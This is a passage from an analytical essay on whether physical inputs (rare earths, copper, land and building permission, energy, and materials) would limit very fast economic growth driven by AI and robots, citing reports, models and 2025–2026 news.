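The 17 rare earth elements are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but rich deposits are unusual. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, puts world reserves at more than 85 million tonnes and 2025 production at 390,000 tonnes. Those reserves would last over 200 years at constant production, or 25 years if production grew 15 percent a year.

Total tonnage is a poor guide, because buyers want some of the elements far more than others. Magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value. The strongest ones contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium so that they keep working when hot. All these elements come out of the ground mixed with others in proportions that miners cannot choose. Prices in 2025 reflected the mismatch:

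| Oxide | Average price per kilogram, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lanthanum | $1 |
| Cerium | $1.71 |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | $69 |
| Dysprosium | $239 |
| Terbium | $1,010 |

The two heavy elements, in the last two rows, come from Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*.

Dysprosium makes up only 2 to 4 percent of a magnet that contains it, but most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. If demand for magnets rose five- or tenfold, miners would have to extract far more lanthanum and cerium than anyone could use. Binder suggests that a rich automated economy would do so anyway and store or discard the surplus. It would process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium. This is wasteful and, with present methods, polluting, but physically possible. We can't check his cost multipliers of 1.7 to 7 against the USGS summaries, because they don't list production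 or reserves of dysprosium separately.

China's dominance is strongest in the later stages of production. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Its share of magnet production was only about half in 2005, and geology can't explain the increase because the location of the deposits hasn't changed.

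### The export controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports dropped sharply in April and May. Some car makers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere had to slow production or close plants for a time. China then granted licences and shipments recovered.

In October 2025 China announced controls on five more elements and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. It suspended these controls for a year in November and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirement stayed in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still needed licences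 for dysprosium and terbium at the start of December 2026.

The controls have since affected customers very differently. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that total Chinese magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even though China restricted sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan. Magnet shipments to the United States were 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

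Japan has suffered much more. Its imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 percent to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, and none came from China in four of the six months. These are Japanese government figures, reported in the Chinese state media article *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (Global Times, 2026), which uses them to argue that Japan cannot do without China. In July China also banned sales of goods with possible military uses to 14 European companies and institutes, according to *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026).

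Dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026, the IEA found. Yet manufacturers use so little rare earth material that tripling all rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 percent. A car maker can easily pay more for dysprosium but cannot finish a car without its rare earth magnets, so losing a shipment does far more damage than a price rise.

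The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is the value of products that depend on rare earths. It is best read as an upper limit on the direct loss, since some firms would find other suppliers or redesign their products. The IEA also estimates that investing about $60 billion over ten years would build enough mines, refineries and magnet factories elsewhere to meet demand outside China. The investment is easy to justify because it is less than 1 percent of the production at risk in a single year. Expertise and equipment are harder to obtain than money. China banned exports of its rare earth processing technology in 2023, and some machines have only one or two suppliers outside the country.

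These controls are a political limit on growth. They could delay a robot boom in Japan or the United States by years while leaving China free to build as many robots as it wanted. As with strict permit rules, world output could still grow quickly if one large country escaped the limit.

### Magnets with less dysprosium

Users can reduce their dependence on dysprosium in several ways, but each has a drawback. Ferrite magnets, made mainly from iron oxide, contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume, so a motor that uses them has to be bigger or weaker. Some motors need no permanent magnets, but they tend to be heavier or less efficient. These drawbacks matter much more in a robot's hand than in a factory pump.

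Less drastic changes can still save a lot. Magnet makers can put dysprosium only where it is needed, near the boundaries between the magnet's crystal grains. Patents cover much of this method, and the equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much outside China as in China. Johnston notes that light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several applications, though substitutes generally work less well.

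After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with manufacturers to reduce the amount they needed, and the IEA reports that Japan's total demand ended up 30 percent lower than in 2010. But Japan's economy was hardly growing. At 15 percent annual growth, a one-time 30 percent cut in rare earths per unit of output would offset about two and a half years of growth in demand.

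### How long a new mine takes

Even where ore is plentiful, the time needed to open mines limits supply. *Acid test* reports an IEA estimate that mines take around 17 years on average to go from discovery to production. At 15 percent annual growth, demand would rise almost 11-fold in that time, so companies would need projects under way with a combined capacity nearly ten times that of all existing mines. If a mine took five years, they would need projects with a combined capacity about equal to that of existing mines.

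The actual pipeline of copper projects is much smaller. The IEA projects that copper use will grow by about 25 percent between 2025 and 2040, or only 1.5 percent a year, and that existing and planned mines will supply 25 percent less than the world requires in 2035. Higher prices would narrow this gap by bringing in more projects and reducing demand. Even so, the gap makes it very unlikely that copper supply could start growing by 10 or 15 percent a year as soon as it was needed.

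Only part of the 17 years is physically necessary. Geologists have to find the deposit and drill many holes to learn its shape and grade. Engineers design the mine, and the company then needs permits and money. Construction usually takes just a few years. Some deposits also sit unused because the copper price is too low to justify a mine, and those idle years raise the average.

The time it takes to open a mine varies widely between projects. Geologists found the Resolution deposit in Arizona in 1995, and the IEA still leaves it out of its supply projections because of lawsuits. In Peru, the Tia Maria project lost its permit in April 2026 and got it back 11 days later. The Kakula deposit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, went from discovery in 2016 to production in 2021. Few mines could match that speed, because Kakula had unusually good ore and was next to a deposit that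 the company already knew well, but it shows that a very large copper mine can open within about five years.

In the simple calculation, ten years of 15 percent growth would use about a third of the copper in identified deposits, so the first decade of a boom would depend mainly on permits, construction and equipment rather than new discoveries. Automation could help most with construction and equipment. It could also speed up drilling, although some exploration would still require trips to remote places and holes hundreds of metres deep.

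Emptying deposits faster also makes copper more expensive to produce. After ten years of 15 percent growth, mines would produce 93 million tonnes a year, enough to exhaust what was left of today's reserves in under six years. A company normally builds a processing plant to last for decades. If it has to build one large enough to empty the deposit in six years, the equipment cost per tonne of copper is much higher.

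Refining looks easier to expand than mining. Copper smelters outside China used less than 70 percent of their capacity in 2025, and the standard fee mines pay them fell to zero for 2026 because smelters were competing for too little ore. Money is not the main obstacle. The IEA estimates that copper mining and refining need about $310 billion of investment through 2040, or roughly $20 billion a year. A boom would need many times more investment, but it would also make the mines far more profitable.

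Existing mines can also lose output. Accidents and other disruptions cut copper production by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, over 6 percent of the world's mine output. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off sulphur supplies, and China then banned exports of sulphuric acid, which miners use to dissolve copper out of some ores. More than 15 percent of new copper depends on this process. If copper supply were expected to grow 15 percent a year, losing 6 percent would cancel about five months of that growth.

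Lithium is the best evidence that mining can nevertheless grow very fast for a long time. According to the USGS, production outside the United States was 6,100 tonnes in 1994, and world production reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025. That is growth of 13 percent a year for 31 years, but the 1994 figure excludes the United States, which was the largest producer at the time, so the world total probably grew by closer to 10 percent a year. Rare earth production grew by 6 percent a year over the same period. But lithium production is still only about 1 percent of copper production by weight, and lithium miners could draw equipment and skilled workers from a much larger mining industry. Copper mining is a large part of that industry, so to grow as fast, it would need its suppliers to expand too.

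Copper could therefore limit growth in the first years of a boom, even if robots later made mines quick to build. If copper supply grew by 3 percent a year for five years, annual GDP growth of 10 percent would require the economy to use 28 percent less copper per unit of output by the end of that period. Growth of 15 percent would require 42 percent less. High prices and a rapid switch to aluminium in cables and buildings might achieve the 28 percent cut, but a 42 percent cut would mean redesigning a large share of the world's electrical equipment in five years.

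## Land

How much the fixed supply of land limits growth depends on whether "land" means surface area, good locations or permission to build. The Earth has enough surface area for energy use to double several more times. Good locations are already scarce, but this raises rents more than it slows industrial growth. Getting permission to build is the most likely cause of delay in the first years of a boom.

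### How much land people use

Farmland covers 48 million square kilometres, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). This is 44 percent of habitable land (all land except glaciers, deserts and other barren ground), so habitable land totals about 109 million square kilometres. The table also includes 2023 figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) and an estimate of built-up land from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025).

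| Type of land | Million square kilometres | Compared with habitable land |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 40.5 | 37% |
| Pasture | 32 | 29% |
| Cropland | 16 | 15% |
| Built-up land | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Deserts and other barren land (not habitable) | about 20 | 18% |

Farming is a clear exception to premise 1. Farmland shrank by 2 percent between 2001 and 2023, while the value of output per hectare rose by more than 60 percent. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that farm output tripled between 1964 and 2023, mostly because farmers got more from existing land. That is only 1.9 percent a year, but food output would not have to keep up with GDP because people can eat only so much. A bigger risk is that richer people eat more meat, since livestock uses 80 percent of farmland and supplies 17 percent of the world's calories.

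Built-up land covers a much smaller area. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it could expand a hundredfold, but they start from a figure three times the UN's, which counts only the ground under buildings and other permanent structures. Built-up land has nearly tripled since 1975, growing by about 2.2 percent a year while world GDP grew by about 3 percent. If that relationship held while GDP grew by 15 percent a year, built-up land would cover 1.3 percent of habitable land after ten years and 10 percent after thirty, when GDP would be 66 times as large.

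Population growth explains only part of this expansion. Japan's built-up area grew by 26 percent between 2000 and 2025, although its population fell by 3 percent. Even so, if everyone used as much built-up land as the average person in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand does now, the total would be about 1.2 million square kilometres, or 1.1 percent of habitable land.

Data centres take up very little land. The company Vantage plans a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that would cover 670 acres (2.7 square kilometres) and need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. That is about 1,300 watts per square metre. At a tenth of that density, all the world's data centres, which together use 55 gigawatts on average, would fit into less than a third of Greater London. Mines cover more land, roughly 100,000 square kilometres worldwide, or about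 0.1 percent of habitable land. Solar power would probably create the largest new demand for land in an automated economy.

### How much land solar power would need

*Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) used satellite images to measure 736 large American solar farms, 92 percent of those built through 2019. In the newest farms, panels that follow the sun averaged 11 watts per square metre over day and night, and fixed panels averaged 12.5. These figures count only the ground occupied by the arrays. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, the array covers 69 percent of the leased site.

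Rows of panels that track the sun typically cover only 25 to 40 percent of the ground in a solar farm, because panels too close together shade each other. Developers accept the gaps because land is cheap. If land became expensive, they could lay panels flat without gaps. In a sunny place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, panels with 25 percent efficiency would then deliver about 40 watts per square metre after losses of a fifth.

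| Average power | Area at 11 W per square metre | Share of habitable land | Area at 40 W per square metre | Share of habitable land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (about today's energy use) | 1.8 million km² | 1.7% | 0.5 million km² | 0.5% |
| 100 TW | 9.1 million km² | 8.3% | 2.5 million km² | 2.3% |
| 500 TW | 45 million km² | 42% | 12.5 million km² | 11% |

If energy use grew by 15 percent a year, panels at the density of existing solar farms would cover as much land as all the world's crops after 16 years, or about three doublings of energy use. At the higher density, this would take 25 years, or five doublings. Competition with farmers would begin earlier, since panels at today's density would cover an area equal to a tenth of all farmland after one and a half doublings.

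But panels can also go on uninhabitable land. The world's 20 million square kilometres of barren land could supply about 220 TW at 11 watts per square metre and 800 TW at 40. These are upper limits, because some of the land is too steep or too remote. Energy use could still double several times before panels would have to displace crops. By 500 TW, waste heat would also be a growing problem, though solar power adds less of it than fuels do.

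Solar developers prefer farmland, which is usually flat and close to roads and power lines. In the part of the United States covered by *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025), 86 percent of large solar farms stand mainly on agricultural land. If land became scarce, higher rents would lead developers to build elsewhere. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 a year for an acre that produces 394 megawatt-hours, the median for panels that turn to follow the sun, and sells the power at $40 per megawatt-hour. Rent is then 6 percent of revenue. If rent rose tenfold, it would be 63 percent, and the developer would do better to build in a desert and pay for a long power line.

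### Why location is different

A square kilometre of Manhattan is worth far more than a square kilometre of Nevada desert because it is close to workers, customers, suppliers and public transport. Buying desert doesn't provide that access, so people compete for land in cities while most of the planet is nearly empty. Cities hold 45 percent of the world's people, but by UN DESA's figures their built-up area is only about 130,000 square kilometres, or 0.12 percent of habitable land.

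The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 how competition for land sets rents. Suppose a factory site near a port saves a company $2 million a year in transport compared with the best rent-free site elsewhere. The company will pay up to $2 million a year in rent for the port site, because at any higher rent it would do better to move. If several companies want the site, the landowner can charge almost that much. Cheap land elsewhere therefore limits the rent that owners of good sites can charge any business that can move.

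Homes are different because people often want to live in one particular place. Suppose a popular district has 10,000 flats and the city allows no more. If everyone's income rises tenfold and residents keep spending 30 percent of it on rent, rents also rise tenfold, and landlords collect the extra money. Residents still have ten times as much to spend on everything else, but the district has no more homes than before.

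This can reduce GDP growth without reducing physical production. If housing and other services tied to scarce locations made up 20 percent of spending and did not grow, while everything else grew by 15 percent, GDP would grow by 12 percent. If they made up 40 percent, GDP would grow by 9 percent, just below Amodei's range. Factories would be just as productive, because higher rent on an existing flat uses no steel or electricity. Higher rent mainly changes who gets paid, though it could slow investment if landlords spent the money on consumption and their tenants would have invested it.

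The fixed-factor growth formula, which divides productivity growth by the fixed factor's share of income, can therefore mislead if we apply it to all rents. The relevant figure for an industrial boom is land's share of the cost of making machines and energy. Full automation should keep that share low, because factories would no longer have to be within commuting distance of workers. Smelters, chemical plants, robot factories and the data centres that train AI models could all move to cheap land with good power. But mines have to stay where the ore is, ports need a coast, and shops, hospitals and restaurants have to be near their customers.

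The supply of good locations can also grow. The number of cities with at least 50,000 people roughly doubled between 1975 and 2025, to more than 12,000. Existing cities can also hold more people. Mumbai has 27,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, while Perth has fewer than 2,000. Robots could make tall buildings much cheaper, but that doesn't help where cities forbid them.

### Permission to build

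Even where land is abundant, planning authorities have to approve its use. If energy supply grew by 15 percent in a year and solar farms provided all the growth, they would need about 270,000 square kilometres at today's density, more than the area of the United Kingdom. That is about 71,000 solar farms the size of Copper Mountain 3. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Renewables Watch*, searched satellite images of the whole world and found 86,410 solar installations larger than one hectare in mid-2024. If that growth continued, authorities would have to approve nearly as many new installations every year, all of them very large, and the number would keep rising.

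Local opposition to AI infrastructure is already strong in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

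Five measures banned data centres completely and twelve banned them in part, often by size. Four towns in Ohio, for example, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Three communities in Maine only paused construction for six months, and nine of the 40 losses were on non-binding questions. The votes took place where the issue was already contentious, so they don't show that 98 percent of American towns would refuse a data centre.

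But the opposition extends beyond a few towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a poll in which 71 percent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Voters worry about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the sites use. Earlier in 2026, at least 11 states were considering laws to pause construction, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*.

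Some of the new rules could affect other industries. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A robot factory could easily exceed one of these limits. A solar farm with an average output of little more than 2 megawatts could too, because it would need over 50 acres. But voters do distinguish between projects. Boulder City, Nevada, leases the land for the Copper Mountain 3 solar farm, but its voters refused to allow data centres in the same valley.

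Some American communities also prohibit solar farms, and others have no rule either way, which leaves developers unsure whether they can build. In a survey that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in 2024, wind and solar developers said that about a third of their siting applications over the previous five years had been cancelled and about half had faced delays of six months or more. Power lines can take much longer. Developers proposed the SunZia line between New Mexico and Arizona in 2006 and did not start building it until 2023. At 15 percent annual growth, the economy would double more than three times in those 17 years.

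### Whether building can move elsewhere

Companies can avoid local opposition much more easily when building a data centre than when building a power line, because a data centre needs only one willing county. Suppose 20 counties decide independently. If each has only a 10 percent chance of accepting a data centre, the chance that at least one accepts is 88 percent. A power line that has to cross all 20 needs every county to agree, and even if each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them do is only 12 percent. Developers can sometimes change the route, and governments can overrule local objections, but both take time.

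If most of a state's voters dislike data centres, a company refused by one county is likely to be refused by the next, and a state law could block new data centres in every county at once. Companies would then have to build in another state or country. The November votes are too recent to show how many will.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a parallel with England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s tried to stop its industrial methods from spreading by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a profitable technology is hard to contain. It is weaker evidence that a whole industry can move to a place where local people don't want it, because a solar farm the size of a county can't be built in secret.

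If a country that welcomed the industry began with 5 percent of the world's energy use and increased that 11-fold, it would use about 11 TW. Solar farms at today's density would need a million square kilometres to supply this, about the area of Egypt. At 40 watts per square metre, they would need 275,000 square kilometres. Singapore would have to import most of its energy, but Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Australia each have enough desert. Local refusals in Ohio could therefore keep Ohio out of a boom while hardly slowing world growth, provided that at least one large, sunny country allowed the building and could get the chips and machines to start.

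## What intelligence alone can and cannot relax

The planet has a fixed amount of copper and desert, but better ideas can increase the output the economy gets from them. According to premise 3, ideas cannot do this fast enough to support growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. A superintelligence would presumably have good ideas much faster than people do. Whether that is enough depends on how much room for improvement is left and how much physical work each idea needs before it is useful.

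Ideas can ease the scarcity of an input in four ways. Producers can use less of it per unit of output, switch to a more common input, find and extract more of it, or get more output from existing plants.

### What a one-off saving is worth

Suppose engineers halve the energy and materials needed for everything the economy makes. If supply stays constant, output can double once. At 15 percent growth this takes five years, and then the economy is as short of inputs as before. If supply grows too, the saving lasts longer. Cutting inputs per unit by a factor m allows growth at a rate g for

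n = ln m / ln[(1 + g) / (1 + r)]

years, where r is the growth rate of supply. For output growth of 15 percent a year, that gives:

| Growth in supply per year | Inputs per unit cut to a half | Cut to a third | Cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 3% | 6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 8% | 11 years | 17 years | 37 years |
| 12% | 26 years | 42 years | 87 years |

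If resource supply stays constant, a tenfold cut in resource use per unit of output would sustain 15 percent annual growth for less than 17 years, so efficiency would have to keep improving. If supply grows by 8 percent a year, gradually halving resource use per unit of output over a decade is enough to sustain the same growth for that period.

### The minimum energy for making a material

Most metals occur in compounds with oxygen or sulphur, and separating them usually takes energy. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum for each separation, which chemists calculate from the Gibbs free energy. No process can use less, however clever its designer. Splitting aluminium oxide at room temperature takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium, or 8.1 megawatt-hours per tonne. Smelters use about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne and also consume carbon electrodes, which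 supply more energy. For iron the minimum is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram.

Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* that the best plants use at most about twice the minimum energy for either metal, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this ratio. His figures come from *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors*, which covers the most efficient processes in commercial use anywhere. A perfect process would therefore save at most about half the energy the best plants use. Average plants could save somewhat more.

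The US Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2016) separates this thermodynamic minimum from a "practical minimum", the energy that plants might use if technologies now under development worked. A superintelligence could lower the practical minimum, but not the thermodynamic one, by inventing better technologies. In steelmaking, for example, plants bake coal into coke and bind fine ore into lumps. Neither step is theoretically necessary, according to the department's *Theoretical Minimum Energies* (2013), and eliminating both would save a lot of energy.

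Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013), in *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, estimated how far such savings could go for steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium, which dominate the energy used to make materials. They asked whether industry could double production by 2050 with half the energy, which would require 75 percent less energy per tonne. According to MIT News, they found that a cut of only about 50 percent was possible, even ignoring cost. Part of that cut came from recycling, which would contribute much less in a boom.

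Some materials have much more room for improvement. The chemical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero, because turning the ore's sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than extracting the metal requires. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy because the ore contains so little of it. Titanium production also uses far more energy than the minimum, but Binder notes that every attempt to replace the present process has failed. Superintelligence might succeed, though the failures suggest that a large theoretical saving can be very hard to achieve.

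Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each kilogram of a material, but better design can reduce the number of kilograms a building needs. Moynihan and Allwood's *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (2014) found that the beams in 23 British buildings used less than half of their capacity on average. Engineers often repeat one beam size across a floor because working out each beam separately costs more than the extra steel. AI could do that work at almost no cost. If lighter designs halved the steel in new buildings, and steelmaking at the thermodynamic minimum halved the energy per tonne, the same energy would support four times as much construction. Construction growing at 15 percent a year would reach that level in ten years.

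Saving energy has a smaller effect on how fast industry could copy itself. In a version of Binder's model with a maximum continuous rate of 1.15, free energy would raise the rate only to about 1.5. The industries that make steel and machine tools would then set the limit.

### Switching to common materials

Substituting aluminium for copper would help a boom most, but Binder's lightweight solar panels would need other substitutions. Making enough panels to deliver 100 TW would take 9.1 million tonnes of iodine (reserves are 6.3 million) and 310,000 tonnes of caesium (reserves are at most 190,000). Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium would be harder to obtain, but Binder thinks engineers could design cells without it.

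AI could search for such a design on a computer, but someone would still have to make the cells and test how long they last outdoors. Substitutes can also create new demands. Gutowski told MIT News that industry has generally been replacing materials with ones that take more energy to make, the opposite of what an energy shortage would require.

AI has had some success in designing materials. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni et al., 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes crystals with chosen properties. The researchers used it to look for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed compounds and measured 169 gigapascals. But a working sample does not by itself reduce industry's need for scarce metals. Manufacturers would also have to produce the material cheaply by the tonne,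 and their customers would have to redesign products around it.

### Finding more ore

Mining companies already use AI to decide where to drill. Botswana Minerals had AI review more than a gigabyte of geological reports, some over 50 years old. The AI identified copper minerals in rock samples that earlier companies had drilled while looking for uranium and diamonds (Nkomfe, 2026, *AI review uncovers historic copper mineralisation targets for Botswana Minerals*). In Nevada, Copper One began drilling its first AI-designed core hole in June 2026 (Mishra, 2026, *Copper One begins AI-designed drilling at Majuba Hill in Nevada*). The American company KoBold Metals uses AI to look for lithium in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, partly by reading colonial-era drilling records (Whitehead, 2026, *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*).

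All three projects are still at the exploration stage and have not yet added to the supply of metal. They show that AI can find useful clues in records that people had never properly combined, which is cheap and needs no robots.

KoBold's Mingomba copper project in Zambia is much further along. KoBold acquired it in December 2022 and used AI to speed up exploration, which identified a rich deposit deep underground. The company has now broken ground on a mine that will cost more than $2.3 billion, according to Hill (2026), *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine*. It did so before finishing the engineering studies. Production should begin in the early 2030s, according to *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*. That would be roughly eight to ten years after the acquisition, whereas KoBold Metals' *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* (2026) says similar projects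 usually take more than 15 years.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because KoBold bought an existing project and has yet to meet its schedule. The company has never built a mine, and this one will be about 1,700 metres deep in an area known for flooding. It doesn't expect to start sinking the shaft until early 2027. Better exploration cannot shorten the digging, and permits and construction will take up most of the remaining years.

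Mingomba should eventually produce more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, about 1.3 percent of the world's current mine output. To raise world copper production by 15 percent in one year, companies would have to open more than 11 mines of that size, and a larger number each year after that.

### Getting more from existing plants

Running existing equipment better gives the quickest gains because it requires little construction. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit and a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers. Google included the simplified circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It was already using the new way of assigning jobs, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity. An economy growing 15 percent a year would grow by that percentage in about two and a half weeks.

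Power grids have more slack because they are built to meet the highest demand of the year, so many power stations stand idle most of the time. Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the US grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual electricity use at peak times. That is more than all the world's data centres now use on average. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. The trial was tiny, but it shows how data centres could fit into the existing grid while companies build new power stations.

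Intelligence can get more out of existing equipment only until that equipment is fully used. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, estimates that AI companies use their chips for new discoveries at about 35 percent of the best possible efficiency, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. He thinks fully automated research could raise this to 90 percent, a 2.6-fold gain. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add only another tenth, and after that researchers would need more chips. McGrew now runs an industrial start-up, so he has a commercial interest in emphasizing physical production, but his arithmetic applies equally to factories and power stations.

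### AI that directs human workers

AI could raise physical output before robots are good enough to replace people. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three overlapping stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things far faster than any factory can today.

During the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise them in real time. It could also plan whole factories and coordinate large construction projects. Forethought estimates the possible gain by multiplying three factors:

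| Change | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers become about as productive as the best ones | about 2 times |
| Firms become about as well run as the best ones | about 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Combined | about 10 times |

Forethought thinks this "could in principle be rolled out quite quickly" but does not say how many years it would take. It calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the conclusions.

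Tenfold seems much too high for a stage without a robot boom. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers and newer machines, so the factors overlap. More importantly, people can't produce ten times as much without more machines and materials. A factory that already runs 80 hours a week can only slightly more than double its hours. With present methods, ten times today's physical output would take around 200 TW of energy and ten times as much ore. Better-directed workers could build the necessary power stations and mines faster, but the work would still take years and use equipment that other industries also needed.

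Some people will also refuse to wear cameras all day, and many accountants would struggle to work as bricklayers. Forethought acknowledges that human adaptability and regulation would affect the pace.

Amodei's forecast requires far less than a tenfold increase. If AI doubled physical output over seven years by directing the work, output would grow by about 10 percent a year. This is conceivable if AI can also speed up the construction of power stations and mines, but it would be a one-off gain. Further growth would require more workers, which in practice means robots.

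Körding and Marinescu argue in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that extra intelligence helps production less and less if physical capacity does not grow with it. They call this "intelligence saturation". Similarly, a baseball player with an infinitely good brain would still miss some balls, because arms can move only so fast.

Suppose physical inputs receive half of all income and their quantity stays fixed. Under the formula for scarce inputs, unlimited intelligence can at most double output if the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and these inputs is 0.5, or increase it eightfold if the elasticity is 0.75. Körding and Marinescu consider this elasticity the crucial number and say that economists should measure it.

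A reader replied that intelligence can design robots and the factories that make them, so physical capacity would not stay fixed. This is the main weakness of the saturation argument as a case against the forecast. Körding and Marinescu allow for physical growth but expect it to be slow, partly because manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. Delays that long would slow an automated industry considerably, but in Binder's model growth would still be well above 20 percent a year before consumption.

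### Robots and very small machines

AI is improving at controlling robots. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), reported in July that an Anthropic model working on its own had completed a set of robot tasks 20 times faster than a previous human record. This result doesn't show whether robots are strong or dexterous enough to build a mine.

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, equivalent to 12 percent annual growth. Forethought estimates that with cheap AI labour and present technology, it could double in about a year. In one of its calculations, American manufacturers produce $2.6 trillion a year and have $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints trillions as billions), so they could replace all their capital in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the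 factories, so Binder's input-output model is a better guide. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought puts the initial doubling time at "a few years", and even four years would mean growth of 19 percent a year.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extrapolates recent production trends to 593 million wheeled robots and about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031. It describes the humanoid figure as much more speculative, because companies are starting from very small numbers and the current growth rate is probably abnormal.

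Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, the robot population would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Nanotechnology could eventually speed this up much further. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that machines with some intelligence could eventually multiply as quickly. But rats eat food that already exists and produce only more rats, while a useful industrial machine would have to help make steel, chips and power lines. The forecast does not depend on nanotechnology, because it needs only much slower doublings.

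### Physical tasks that machines may not take over

Machines can easily do some things that people find hard, such as long calculations, but do poorly at things that toddlers manage, such as picking up an unfamiliar toy. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to a growth model by Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually do all essential work. Bara assumes that some essential physical tasks take so much computing that people have to keep doing them. Under that assumption, workers keep a fixed share of income, however much computing power the economy has.

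Growth could be fast even if some work still needed people. In Bara's model, output growth is a weighted average of growth in computing and growth in physical work. With equal weights, output grows by 10 percent a year if computing grows by 20 percent and physical work does not grow. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, and growth would be slower if the elasticity were lower.

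Bara's numerical example puts the automation of physical work about 92 years away. But it uses an estimate of the world's AI computing power per second as the total for a year, which makes that total about 30 million times too small. Correcting this error reduces the wait to about six years. The example also covers only half a million full-time workers. For a billion workers, the corrected wait would be about 44 years at Bara's assumed growth in computing of 22 percent a year, or 13 years if computing doubled every year. Bara presents the numbers as an illustration, and they don't reliably predict when automation will happen. His result that people keep a share of income forever follows directly from the assumption that machines can never do certain tasks.

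### How quickly ideas could arrive

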